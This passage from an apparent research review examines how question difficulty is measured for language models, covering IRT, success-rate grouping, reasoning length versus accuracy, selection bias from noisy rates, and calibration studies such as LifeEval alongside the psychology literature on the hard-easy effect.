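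Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a question can become harder for models without becoming harder for people. They trained a model to rewrite competition problems so that other models would fail more often. Some rewrites changed only the wording, for example by stating the conditions more formally, and kept the required reasoning the same. Average accuracy on these rewrites fell from 80% to 69% for the problems that had been easiest for models, and from 63% to 44% for the hardest. The researchers assume that the new wording makes no difference to people but did not test this. Some models may also have seen the original wording in training, which would make the originals look too easy.

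A comparison from May 2026 gives more support to human labels. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng et al., 2026) estimated difficulty from the results of 140 models on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems from all five levels. Overall, the median difficulty for models rose with the human level, though there were exceptions within subjects, such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Difficulty also varied more among problems at the higher levels.

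This is compatible with the near-zero correlation that Kordi and colleagues found on MATH. They used the number of steps rather than the level, and all their problems came from level 5, where Qu and colleagues found the most variation. The levels seem good enough to separate broad groups of mathematics problems, but they are much less reliable for predicting which of two problems is harder for a model.

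### What an IRT score depends on

An IRT score describes a question's difficulty for the models that supplied the results, so it could change with a different set of models. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing each of their 12 models in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest individual correlation was 0.91. Li and colleagues added five models to their 35 and saw almost no change.

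Both checks keep most of the models the same, so they do not show what would happen if, for example, reasoning models replaced ordinary ones. The results for GPT-OSS suggest that the difficulty ranking of the questions could then change considerably. A question also gets a low difficulty score if many of the models saw it in training, and Kordi and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

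IRT also has less of an advantage over a plain error rate than its users sometimes claim. When every model attempts two questions and the same number solve each, the Rasch model should rate the questions equally difficult. Li and colleagues report IRT difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78 for two such questions, each solved by 13 of their 35 models, and attribute the gap to stronger models solving the first but not the second. The gap must instead come from the 400 simulated test-takers they added to the data, or from approximations in the fitting. In their comparison with DeepMath's ratings, IRT without the simulated test-takers gave the same correlation as the error rate, 0.336.

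A more basic limit is the assumption that all questions and models fit on one scale. If they did, a stronger model would rarely do worse than a weaker one on any question. Sun and colleagues found that this happened in 4% of comparisons on AIME 2024 and 5% on a set of logic puzzles, but in 25% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 26% on medical exam questions. Lucky guesses explain some of the difference, since the science and medical questions are multiple-choice. Even so, one scale seems to fit mathematics and logic better than specialist knowledge.

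The two-parameter version of IRT, which Qu and colleagues used, relaxes the assumption slightly by giving each question its own discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. This can make the order of two questions depend on the model:

| | Chance of solving question A | Chance of solving question B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 0 | 12% | 27% |
| Model with ability 2 | 88% | 50% |

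Question A has a discrimination of 2 and question B has a discrimination of 0.5. A is harder for the weaker model and easier for the stronger one, so which question is harder depends on the model. The difficulties that Qu and colleagues report for MATH-500 apply to a model with an ability of 0, and the questions could rank differently for a much stronger model. Sun and colleagues found that a standard statistical criterion favoured the one-parameter version on 21 of 25 benchmarks. But that criterion penalizes extra parameters, and results from only 12 models provide little information about each question's discrimination.

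The one-parameter version makes a clear prediction about reasoning. Suppose that reasoning raises a model's ability from $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta$ and leaves the difficulty of every question unchanged. The gain in accuracy on a question of difficulty $b$ is then:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\delta-b)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The gain is largest when $b=\theta+\delta/2$, halfway between the model's ability without reasoning and its ability with it. If $\theta$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 2, reasoning raises accuracy by 46 points on a question of difficulty 1, but by only 4 points on a question of difficulty −3 or 5. In this sense, reasoning helps most at medium difficulty. However, as long as $\delta$ is positive, the formula gives a gain at every difficulty. If reasoning reliably helps a model with arithmetic and harms it on artificial grammars, a single scale of ability and difficulty cannot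 describe both effects.

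## A model's own success rate as a measure of difficulty

Under the one-parameter IRT model, reasoning raises accuracy most on questions of medium difficulty. A simple way to find such questions is to measure one model's success rate over many attempts. This avoids the mismatch between difficulty for people and difficulty for models, but it requires an answer key and a lot of computation.

A model's success rate also depends on how it makes the attempts. If the model reasons every time, the rate measures how hard a question is with reasoning. Sorting questions by this rate can show whether the model would do better with more or less reasoning, but not whether it needs to reason at all.

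### Sorting questions into groups

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) drew 2,048 answers to each of 500 MATH questions from a version of Google's PaLM 2, then divided the questions into five equal groups by the model's success rate. They credit this use of success rate to an earlier paper by Lightman and colleagues. The groups predicted the benefit of extra computation better than the dataset's five human-assigned levels did.

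In one experiment, the extra computation went into sampling or search guided by a second model (a verifier), not simply into longer reasoning. The researchers either sampled many complete solutions and used the verifier's scores to choose an answer, or ran a beam search, which scores partial solutions after each step and continues only the best ones. With larger budgets, beam search did worse on the two easiest groups, probably because it exploited flaws in the verifier's scores. It beat sampling complete solutions on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest.

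In another experiment, the model revised its own answers, and it did best on easy questions when all the computation went to revisions. So the benefit at each level of difficulty depends on how the extra computation is used. Choosing a method for each difficulty group matched the standard approach with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 answers per question needed to form the groups.

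Equal-sized groups are less useful when a model can solve most of the questions easily. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76% of the MATH-500 questions more than 80% of the time, so at least three of five equal groups would contain only easy questions. The paper instead uses fixed thresholds, with success rates of 50% to 100% for easy questions, 10% to 50% for medium and below 10% for hard.

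### Partly solvable questions

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested at which levels of difficulty the length of reasoning matters. They sampled 64 answers per question from three small Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. They called a question hard if the model solved it at most 25% of the time, easy if it solved it more than 75% of the time, and partly solvable in between. To compare lengths across questions, they measured how far each answer's length was from the average length of the correct answers to the same question.

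On partly solvable questions, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average length and fell for much shorter or longer answers. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on hard ones at almost every length. Three models from other families gave broadly similar results, though the pattern was clearer in some than in others.

Part of this pattern follows from the success rates themselves. Suppose a researcher splits the attempts at a question into a shorter half and a longer half. If the model solves the question with probability $p$, the largest possible gap in accuracy between the halves is:

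$$2\min(p,\,1-p)$$

The gap in accuracy between the shorter and longer halves can reach 100 points when the success rate is 50%, but at 95% it can't exceed 10 points, even if every failure falls in the longer half. Length could be just as strongly related to failure on easy questions, but there are too few failures for it to change accuracy much. Either way, adjusting the length of reasoning can't gain much on questions that the model already solves.

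The position of the peak also needs care. Because the researchers centred the lengths on the correct answers, accuracy will tend to peak near the centre whenever wrong answers vary more in length than right ones. And few questions were partly solvable, as the researchers' counts of easy and hard questions imply:

| Model | Partly solvable in GSM8K (of 1,319) | Partly solvable in MATH-500 (of 500) |
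|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 23 |

### Rewarding short or long reasoning

A relation between length and accuracy doesn't show that changing the length would change the accuracy. He and colleagues therefore trained the models with rewards that favoured short or long reasoning:

$$r_{\text{short}}=y-\frac{L}{L_{\max}},\qquad r_{\text{long}}=y+\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

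Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the reasoning, and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum, 6,144 tokens. They then compared each trained model with the original on MATH questions, grouped by the original model's success rate.

The short reward made reasoning shorter in all groups. Accuracy barely changed on the hardest and easiest questions, but it rose on many questions with a success rate between 25% and 50%. The long reward made reasoning longer, and accuracy on partly solvable questions rose in some cases and fell in others. He et al. conclude that giving harder questions more tokens is often the wrong policy.

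However, both rewards also give credit for right answers, so training could have raised accuracy regardless of its effect on length. The paper's main results suggest that it did, since training that rewarded only right answers raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 52.7% to 54.8% and cut its output by 30%. A model trained this way is therefore a fairer baseline for the short reward than the original model.

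Later in training, both rewards had side effects. Under the short reward, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers became longer again, and more of its responses contained no usable answer. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning collapsed to very short text after about 35 steps, and its accuracy dropped. Under the long reward, all three models wrote close to the length limit and repeated themselves more. This is unsurprising, because the formula gives a wrong answer of the maximum length a reward of 1, almost as much as the 1.16 for a right answer of 1,000 tokens.

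The researchers' own method, CARE, sets the preferred reasoning length separately for each question. During training, the model answers a question 16 times. If the eight shorter answers are right more often than the eight longer ones, the reward favours short reasoning, and if the longer ones do better, it favours long reasoning. In a tie, the reward depends only on correctness, so length doesn't affect the reward for questions that the model always or never solves.

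CARE's largest gain over ordinary training was about 4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B on the 2026 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The gains averaged 2.6 points across four benchmarks for the two smaller models and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. CARE also cut Qwen3-4B's output by more than 37% compared with the original model, but by only 11% compared with ordinary training, which alone produced most of the reduction.

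The signal that sets the direction is noisy. If the model solves a question half the time, the two halves of a batch would differ in accuracy in about 80% of batches even if length had no effect. These errors should partly cancel over a training run, but the direction for a single question is weak evidence that longer or shorter reasoning would help.

### Across questions and within one question

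Claims that long reasoning harms accuracy often mix comparisons across questions with comparisons between attempts at the same question. Across questions, long reasoning tends to go with wrong answers because hard questions lead to both. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in both reasoning models and ordinary models. Difficulty is the same for every attempt at one question, so it can't explain why longer attempts succeed more or less often than shorter ones.

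The two relations can even have opposite signs. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one:

| | Short attempts | Right | Long attempts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard question | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both together | 100 | 76 (76%) | 100 | 43 (43%) |

Long attempts are more accurate than short ones on each question, by 5 and 10 points. When the two questions are pooled, long attempts appear 33 points less accurate, because most of them are at the hard question. A researcher who saw only the pooled result might shorten the model's reasoning and lower its accuracy on both questions.

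Inputs of the same length can still differ in difficulty. In *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, longer reasoning was associated with more errors among inputs of the same length, and the paper suggests that harder problems may be part of the reason.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, made the comparison within questions. They drew 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models and compared the answer with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. They left out unfinished answers, so a token limit can't have produced the result. These are the average accuracies on three sets of competition mathematics:

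| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Among attempts at the same question, the longest were much less accurate than the shortest, by up to 34.5 points. The shortest attempts beat random ones less consistently. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with random ones, though that difference is less than two questions, at 3.3 points each.

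When the researchers split the questions in the same data into thirds by success rate, the average answer was up to 2.9 times as long in the hardest third as in the easiest. Right answers were shorter than wrong ones within each third of the mathematics questions, but in the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, all four models gave right answers that were as long as their wrong ones or slightly longer.

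### Why longer attempts fail more often

Even among attempts at the same question, errors may lead to longer reasoning rather than result from it, as in the natural tests by Gema and colleagues. Hassid and colleagues found that wrong attempts contained more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which fits this explanation.

They also ran a small test of whether length itself affects accuracy. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten reasoning texts for each. Average accuracy in mathematics was 57.9% after training on the shortest texts, 56.0% after the longest and 56.3% after the random ones. These differences are far smaller than those in the table, which suggests that length itself does not cause most of the gap between short and long attempts.

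In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per question from ten reasoning models. They subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness to remove differences in difficulty between questions. Shorter reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy for most models, but the share of steps in abandoned approaches predicted failure more consistently than length did. Deleting an abandoned approach from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer substantially raised accuracy, so failed attempts seem to mislead the model even after it abandons them.

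The relation between length and accuracy was most consistently significant on the harder mathematics questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can solve an easy question in several ways, so which one it uses matters less. The easy questions also provide less data, because the analysis has to drop every question that a model got right in all 16 attempts. A nonsignificant result on those questions is therefore only weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

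*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a similar pattern in multiplication, where difficulty can be measured by the number of digits instead of the model's success rate. DeepSeek-R1 multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly however long it reasoned, and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits. Reasoning length could therefore matter only for sizes in between. On several individual AIME problems, accuracy rose with reasoning length and then fell.

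### Controlling for a difficulty level

Many studies have only one answer per question and control for a difficulty label instead. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini on 4,428 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a right answer changes with reasoning length among problems in the same mathematical field and difficulty tier (out of four). For every additional 1,000 tokens, accuracy was lower by 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

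These controls remove only part of the effect of difficulty. Each difficulty tier covers about a quarter of the problems, and the model will still write more on the harder problems within a tier. Finer labels gave similar results, but a human label can miss much of what makes a problem hard for a model. The researchers suggest that models may simply reason for longer on problems they can't solve.

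Comparing the two effort settings is more informative because it changes the amount of reasoning on the same problems. High effort more than doubled the tokens used and raised accuracy by about 4 points. So more reasoning helped o3-mini slightly overall, even though its longer answers were more often wrong at both settings. The slope is flatter at high effort mainly because the same answers are spread over a wider range of lengths. Doubling every length would by itself cut the slope from 1.96 to 0.98.

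### The best budget for each level

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter models (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1-32B) fixed reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they forced it to answer. On MATH-500, the budget with the highest accuracy rose from 1,000 tokens for level 1 problems to 7,500 for level 5.

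The two studies define "hard" differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that length makes little difference on hard questions. Qwen3-8B solves 85% of MATH-500 problems more than three-quarters of the time, so many level 5 problems are probably easy for it by success rate. A model can reliably solve a problem that needs a lot of reasoning if it gets enough tokens. Also, a model that chooses its own reasoning length rarely chooses one as short as a forced budget can impose.

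The evidence that reasoning beyond the best budget does harm is weaker, because forcing a model to continue after it has finished could itself cause errors. Zhou and colleagues checked this with 312 answers that had run past 8,000 tokens without being forced, and accuracy fell with length there too. But those answers are to different questions, and the longer ones probably belong to the harder questions, so the check doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

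Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. On 60 AIME problems, the researchers count how often the distilled R1 model's answer changes between right and wrong as the token budget grows. From 8,000 tokens upwards, they report 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. Accuracy should have fallen by 16,000 tokens, but they report a rise from 53.8% to 54.9%. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the counts imply a net gain of 111 problems in a set of only 60. These counts can't be right as described, which is a reason to treat the exact best budgets with caution too.

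### The bias from sorting on noisy rates

Success rates create a problem of their own when a researcher estimates them from a few attempts. Take a question that a model solves exactly half the time, and suppose the researcher makes four attempts:

| Right answers out of four | Chance | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 75% |
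| 4 | 1 in 16 | 100% |

If the hard group contains every question with an observed rate of 25% or less, this question will land there 5 times in 16. Its average observed rate in those cases is 20%:

$$\frac{1\times 0\%+4\times 25\%}{5}=20\%$$

A fresh set of attempts will again succeed half the time, so accuracy on the question will seem to rise by 30 points even if nothing has changed. In the 5 cases out of 16 with three or four right answers, the observed rate averages 80%, so accuracy will seem to fall by 30 points on a fresh run.

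If a researcher sorted questions by a model's success in a few attempts without reasoning, then used those same attempts as the baseline for measuring the gain from reasoning, reasoning would appear to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones even if it had no effect. This is an example of the shared-term problem. Chance error matters little in averages over whole datasets, like those in the 18-task study, but it can dominate when each question is scored separately.

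A real example comes from *SkillsBench*, a benchmark that compares attempts with and without added "skills" rather than different lengths of reasoning. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed its results, selecting cases with a success rate of at least 80% without the skill. Skills appeared to lower the success rate by 16.1 points on the attempts used for selection, but by only 0.5 points on held-out attempts (95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1). Nearly all of the apparent harm on these easy cases therefore came from using the same attempts to select the cases and measure the effect.

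Cases selected because they had got worse with the skill still showed an average loss of 9.9 points on the held-out attempts, compared with 56.2 on the original ones. The interval for the held-out loss excludes zero, so the bias exaggerated a real effect in that group.

The remedy is to sort questions using one set of attempts and score them using another. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's answers, does this thoroughly. It splits the attempts under each condition in half, selects questions with one half and measures the change with the other. It then swaps the halves, repeats this over many random splits and averages the results. Researchers who sort questions only by the model's success rate without reasoning need to split only the attempts made without reasoning.

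More attempts also reduce the bias. With 64 attempts, the chance that a question with a true rate of 50% has a measured rate of 25% or less is below 1 in 10,000, and with the 2,048 that Snell and colleagues used, it is negligible. Questions near a boundary can still land in the wrong group. With 64 attempts, a question with a true rate of 30% will land in the bottom group nearly a quarter of the time.

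This bias matters slightly for the training tests by He and colleagues, who group questions by the original model's accuracy and measure the change from that accuracy. They report slight gains in the hardest group and slight losses in the easiest, the same pattern that sorting alone would produce. If they used 64 attempts per question here too, the bias would be too small to explain large gains on partly solvable questions, but it could account for the slight changes at the extremes.

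### Dividing one budget between questions

If extra reasoning helps mainly on some questions, a model with a limited budget should spend it on those. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models do this, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 problems from Omni-MATH. The model saw all the problems at once, along with the points for each and a single limit on its reasoning tokens. It could answer in any order and skip any problem. The researchers tested seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and measured the tokens spent on each problem by looking for problem numbers in the reasoning.

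The models mostly worked through the exam in the order given and ran short of tokens for the later questions. These correlations are averages over the seven models:

| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Harder questions received more tokens, but this relationship weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues infer that the models react to difficulty while working on a question and don't plan for it in advance. When told to plan, the models spread their tokens over more questions, but which questions they chose still had little to do with how many points each was worth.

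In one version, easy questions carried the most points. Putting the hard questions first lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points compared with putting the easy ones first. The scores of the five smaller models did not consistently fall.

On long exams, dividing the token budget equally among the questions worked better than letting the models divide it. For the equal split, the researchers gave each question its own prompt and the same number of tokens. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 20, all seven models scored lower that way, by an average of 5.0 points. Some of that difference may come from the separate prompts, which also meant that the models didn't have to handle 20 questions at once.

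To see whether the tokens went to questions worth attempting, the researchers also gave each model every question on its own, with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed on their own. But each model had only one attempt per question, and it would fail half the time on a question that it solves 50% of the time. Some of the tokens counted as wasted therefore probably went to partly solvable questions, where extra reasoning may be most useful.

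## Calibration when difficulty is set exactly

Success rates and human labels only estimate how hard a question is. Michael and colleagues devised a task, LifeEval, for which they can calculate the best possible chance of success before any model answers. Their May 2026 study tested 11 models on LifeEval and five ordinary question sets. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance.

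A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider window makes the question easier.

### One question worked through

Suppose an American man has lived to at least 25 and the window is 5 years. In an example from Michael and colleagues, the model guesses 78 and states a confidence of 35%. The guess counts as right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. The probability of that comes from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which shows how many of 100,000 people would survive to each age at the death rates of 2022. The researchers add up the chances of death at each age in the window:

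$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i=\frac{l_{k-r}-l_{k+r+1}}{l_a}$$

$k$ is the guess, $r$ the window and $a$ the age already reached. $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from $a$ to age $i$, $q_i$ is the chance of dying within a year of reaching $i$, and $l_i$ is the number of people in the table who reach $i$. The fraction on the right gives the same result with less work by dividing the deaths inside the window by the number alive at age $a$. Of 97,963 men alive at 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. So 28,822 of them, or 29.4%, die inside the window, and a confidence of 35% is 5.6 points too high.

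The best possible guess is 85, with a 34.7% chance of being right. Michael and colleagues define the question's difficulty as one minus this best chance, or 0.65. For the same man, the four windows give:

| Window | Best guess | Chance with the best guess | Chance with a guess of 78 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85 | 9.9% | 8.1% | 0.90 |
| 5 years | 85 | 34.7% | 29.4% | 0.65 |
| 10 years | 83 | 58.8% | 54.7% | 0.41 |
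| 20 years | 77 | 86.0% | 85.8% | 0.14 |

The window affects the score far more than the guess does, so a model with only a rough idea of life expectancy can still score close to the maximum. The score is a calculated probability, so luck doesn't affect the accuracy figures. The researchers originally planned to mark each guess right or wrong, and they list the change among their departures from that plan.

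### Similar scores, different confidence

The five reasoning models and six chat models guessed almost equally well, but their confidence differed:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per 1-point rise in difficulty | 0.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Correlation between confidence and the true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

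The best possible mean score was 56.8%, so neither group had much room to improve, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of calibration. A gain in accuracy can lower ECE by itself, but the 1.4-point difference in accuracy can account for only about 0.01 of the 0.113 gap in ECE, so nearly all of the gap comes from confidence.

The slope in the fourth row shows how much confidence responds to difficulty. Because the guesses were nearly as good as possible, each 1-point rise in difficulty lowered the score by about 1 point. A model whose confidence fell by the same amount would have a slope of 0, and a model that always stated the same confidence would have a slope of 1. For each 1-point rise in difficulty, confidence fell by an average of about 0.83 points in the reasoning models and 0.27 points in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had a mean confidence of 80% that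 barely changed with difficulty (slope 0.996).

Average confidence across all 11 models was 34.2% with the 1-year window, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% with the 20-year window, where the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true chance rose by 82.

Every model had instructions to reason first, and the chat and reasoning labels reflect how companies market the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is labeled a chat model, but its slope of 0.19 matches o3's and is lower than the 0.33 of Claude Sonnet 4, which is labeled a reasoning model.

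DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most closely matched pair because they share a base model. R1 had a slope of 0.05 and an ECE of 0.031, while V3 had a slope of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.124. The difference could still come from R1's additional training or from the longer reasoning it writes. Only tests of one model with reasoning on and off can begin to separate these two explanations.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

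Confidence that moves too little is enough to produce the hard-easy effect. Imagine a model whose confidence changes by only 4 points for every 10-point change in accuracy:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | +24 points |
| 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| 90% | 66% | −24 points |

The model's mean confidence across the four sets equals its mean accuracy, so it is not overconfident overall. It still looks overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones.

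Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff pointed out this pattern in people in 1977. On two-option general-knowledge questions, people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right. Psychologists proposed several mental causes, such as a tendency to search memory for evidence supporting a chosen answer.

Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that random error could be responsible for apparent overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a forecaster knows the right probability of each event but reports it 20 points too high or too low at random. Half of the events have a 60% chance and half have an 80% chance. Every report of 80% then concerns an event with a 60% chance and looks overconfident, while every report of 60% concerns an event with an 80% chance and looks underconfident. If a researcher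 instead groups the events by their true chance, mean confidence is exactly right in both groups. The same judgments can therefore look biased or unbiased, depending on whether the researcher groups them by reported or true probability.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, set out three statistical sources of the hard-easy effect:

- **The ends of the scale.** Confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right figure is 10% and a person errs by 20 points in either direction, the reports are 30% and 0%, which average 15%. Near the top of the scale, the same errors pull the average down.
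- **Luck in the accuracy score.** Someone who has a 75% chance on every question, and always states 75%, will by chance get 13 right on one 20-question test and 17 on another. This person will look overconfident by 10 points on the first test and underconfident by 10 on the second. It is another case of the shared-term problem, because accuracy defines the difficulty and also enters the overconfidence.
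- **Imperfect correlation.** If confidence and true accuracy are only loosely related across question sets, the sets with the lowest accuracy will tend to have confidence that is less extreme.

To see how much the ends of the scale and luck matter, the researchers reanalysed 17 datasets from their own laboratory. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each 1-point rise in accuracy. Correcting for both reduced this to 0.20, which was no longer statistically significant. The correction for luck used half of the questions to measure accuracy and the other half to measure overconfidence, much like sorting questions on one set of attempts and scoring them on another.

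How the questions were chosen also affected calibration. Across the wider literature, people's confidence averaged 73% both on questions drawn at random from a subject and on questions picked by experimenters. Their accuracy was 72% on the random questions but 64% on the picked ones, probably because the experimenters picked more trick questions.

Other psychologists defended overconfidence as a real bias. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, answered both the psychological and the methodological objections. Juslin and colleagues replied that this and similar studies relied on hard questions, where the statistics alone predict overconfidence. Harvey (1997) objected that the statistical critics were using "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon than psychologists had set out to explain, and that some overconfidence remained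 even with randomly drawn questions.

### What the size of the effect can show

The presence of a hard-easy effect reveals very little about a judge, according to Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. If $d$ is the accuracy on a set of questions and $f$ the mean confidence, the effect appears whenever

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(d,f)}{\mathrm{var}(d)}<1$$

The left side is how many points confidence rises for each 1-point rise in accuracy. Someone who answers at random and always states the same confidence meets this condition. So does someone whose confidence is exactly right for every question, because luck makes accuracy vary between tests. Merkle adds that "insensitivity to difficulty" describes the result but doesn't explain it.

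LifeEval avoids the most serious part of this criticism. Luck doesn't affect its scores, so a model whose confidence always matched the true chance would have a slope of exactly 0. The size of the slope is therefore informative, even though a positive slope alone is unsurprising. Slopes of 0.17 and 0.73 reflect a real difference in how strongly confidence responds to difficulty.

The ends of the scale still have some influence, but they don't explain the results well. Errors in both directions would have to be about 59 points each to raise average confidence from 9.6% to 34.2% with the 1-year window. Errors that large would lower average confidence to about 67% with the 20-year window, but the models averaged 80.5%.

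Michael and colleagues say the effect occurs because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. However, they group questions by true difficulty, as in the forecaster example, so random noise alone would mostly cancel out. The models' confidence must also have stayed too close to some usual level.

Keeping confidence near its usual level can be sensible when it's unclear how hard a question is. In 2008, Moore and Healy proposed that people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones because they have imperfect information about it. Staying near a usual level is harder to justify for models on LifeEval, because each question states the width of the window. A 1-year window covers 3 possible ages and a 20-year window covers 41.

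Difficulty is often less visible. *Wrong and More Confident* reports a test of 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but the models rated the problems that contained it as easier. The loss did not differ detectably between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

LifeEval also differs from most benchmarks in what makes it hard. More reasoning can make a difficult algebra problem easy, but it can't reveal when a particular man will die. LifeEval therefore can't show whether reasoning raises accuracy more on harder questions, or whether models recognize the difficulty of a problem that needs many steps.

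### Knowledge of the life tables

A model that remembers the life table can calculate its confidence, as in the worked example. A low ECE would then show skill at a probability problem, which is different from knowing one's own limits. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read all 8,261 answers for signs that a model had used specific values from the table. It found strong evidence in 22% of them, with large differences between models:

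| Model | Answers with strong evidence | Confidence rounded to a multiple of 5% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 29% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 18% | 0.09 |
| o3 | 50% | 70% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 49% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 99% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

Differences in rounding support the idea that some models did the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave unrounded figures on LifeEval, but at least 99% of their figures on HaluEval, where models judge whether a given answer is correct, were multiples of 5%. Long reasoning may also be what lets models recall the table and add up the deaths.

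Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the best evidence that recall isn't necessary. Only one of its answers showed strong signs of recall, yet its slope was 0.18, about the same as o3's. Its slope was also 0.18 on the 692 answers with no evidence of recall.

Restricting the whole analysis to such answers barely changed the group averages, which were now 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. But this left only 45 answers from DeepSeek-R1, 36 from o3 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the slope for o3 rose to 0.41. These three models were the most likely to have used the table, and there is too little data to tell how well calibrated they would be without it.

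### Ordinary questions in the same study

The reasoning models' advantage in calibration was much smaller on most of the ordinary question sets. SciQ has science questions, SAT-EN has reading questions from a college admission test, BoolQ has true-or-false questions, and LSAT-AR has the logic games from the law school exam. The figures are averages over the models in each group:

| Question set | Reasoning: accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Chat: accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
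|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 97% | 91% | 0.06 | 95% | 91% | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN | 97% | 84% | 0.14 | 92% | 80% | 0.16 |
| BoolQ | 85% | 93% | 0.10 | 80% | 92% | 0.12 |
| LSAT-AR | 75% | 86% | 0.19 | 45% | 82% | 0.40 |

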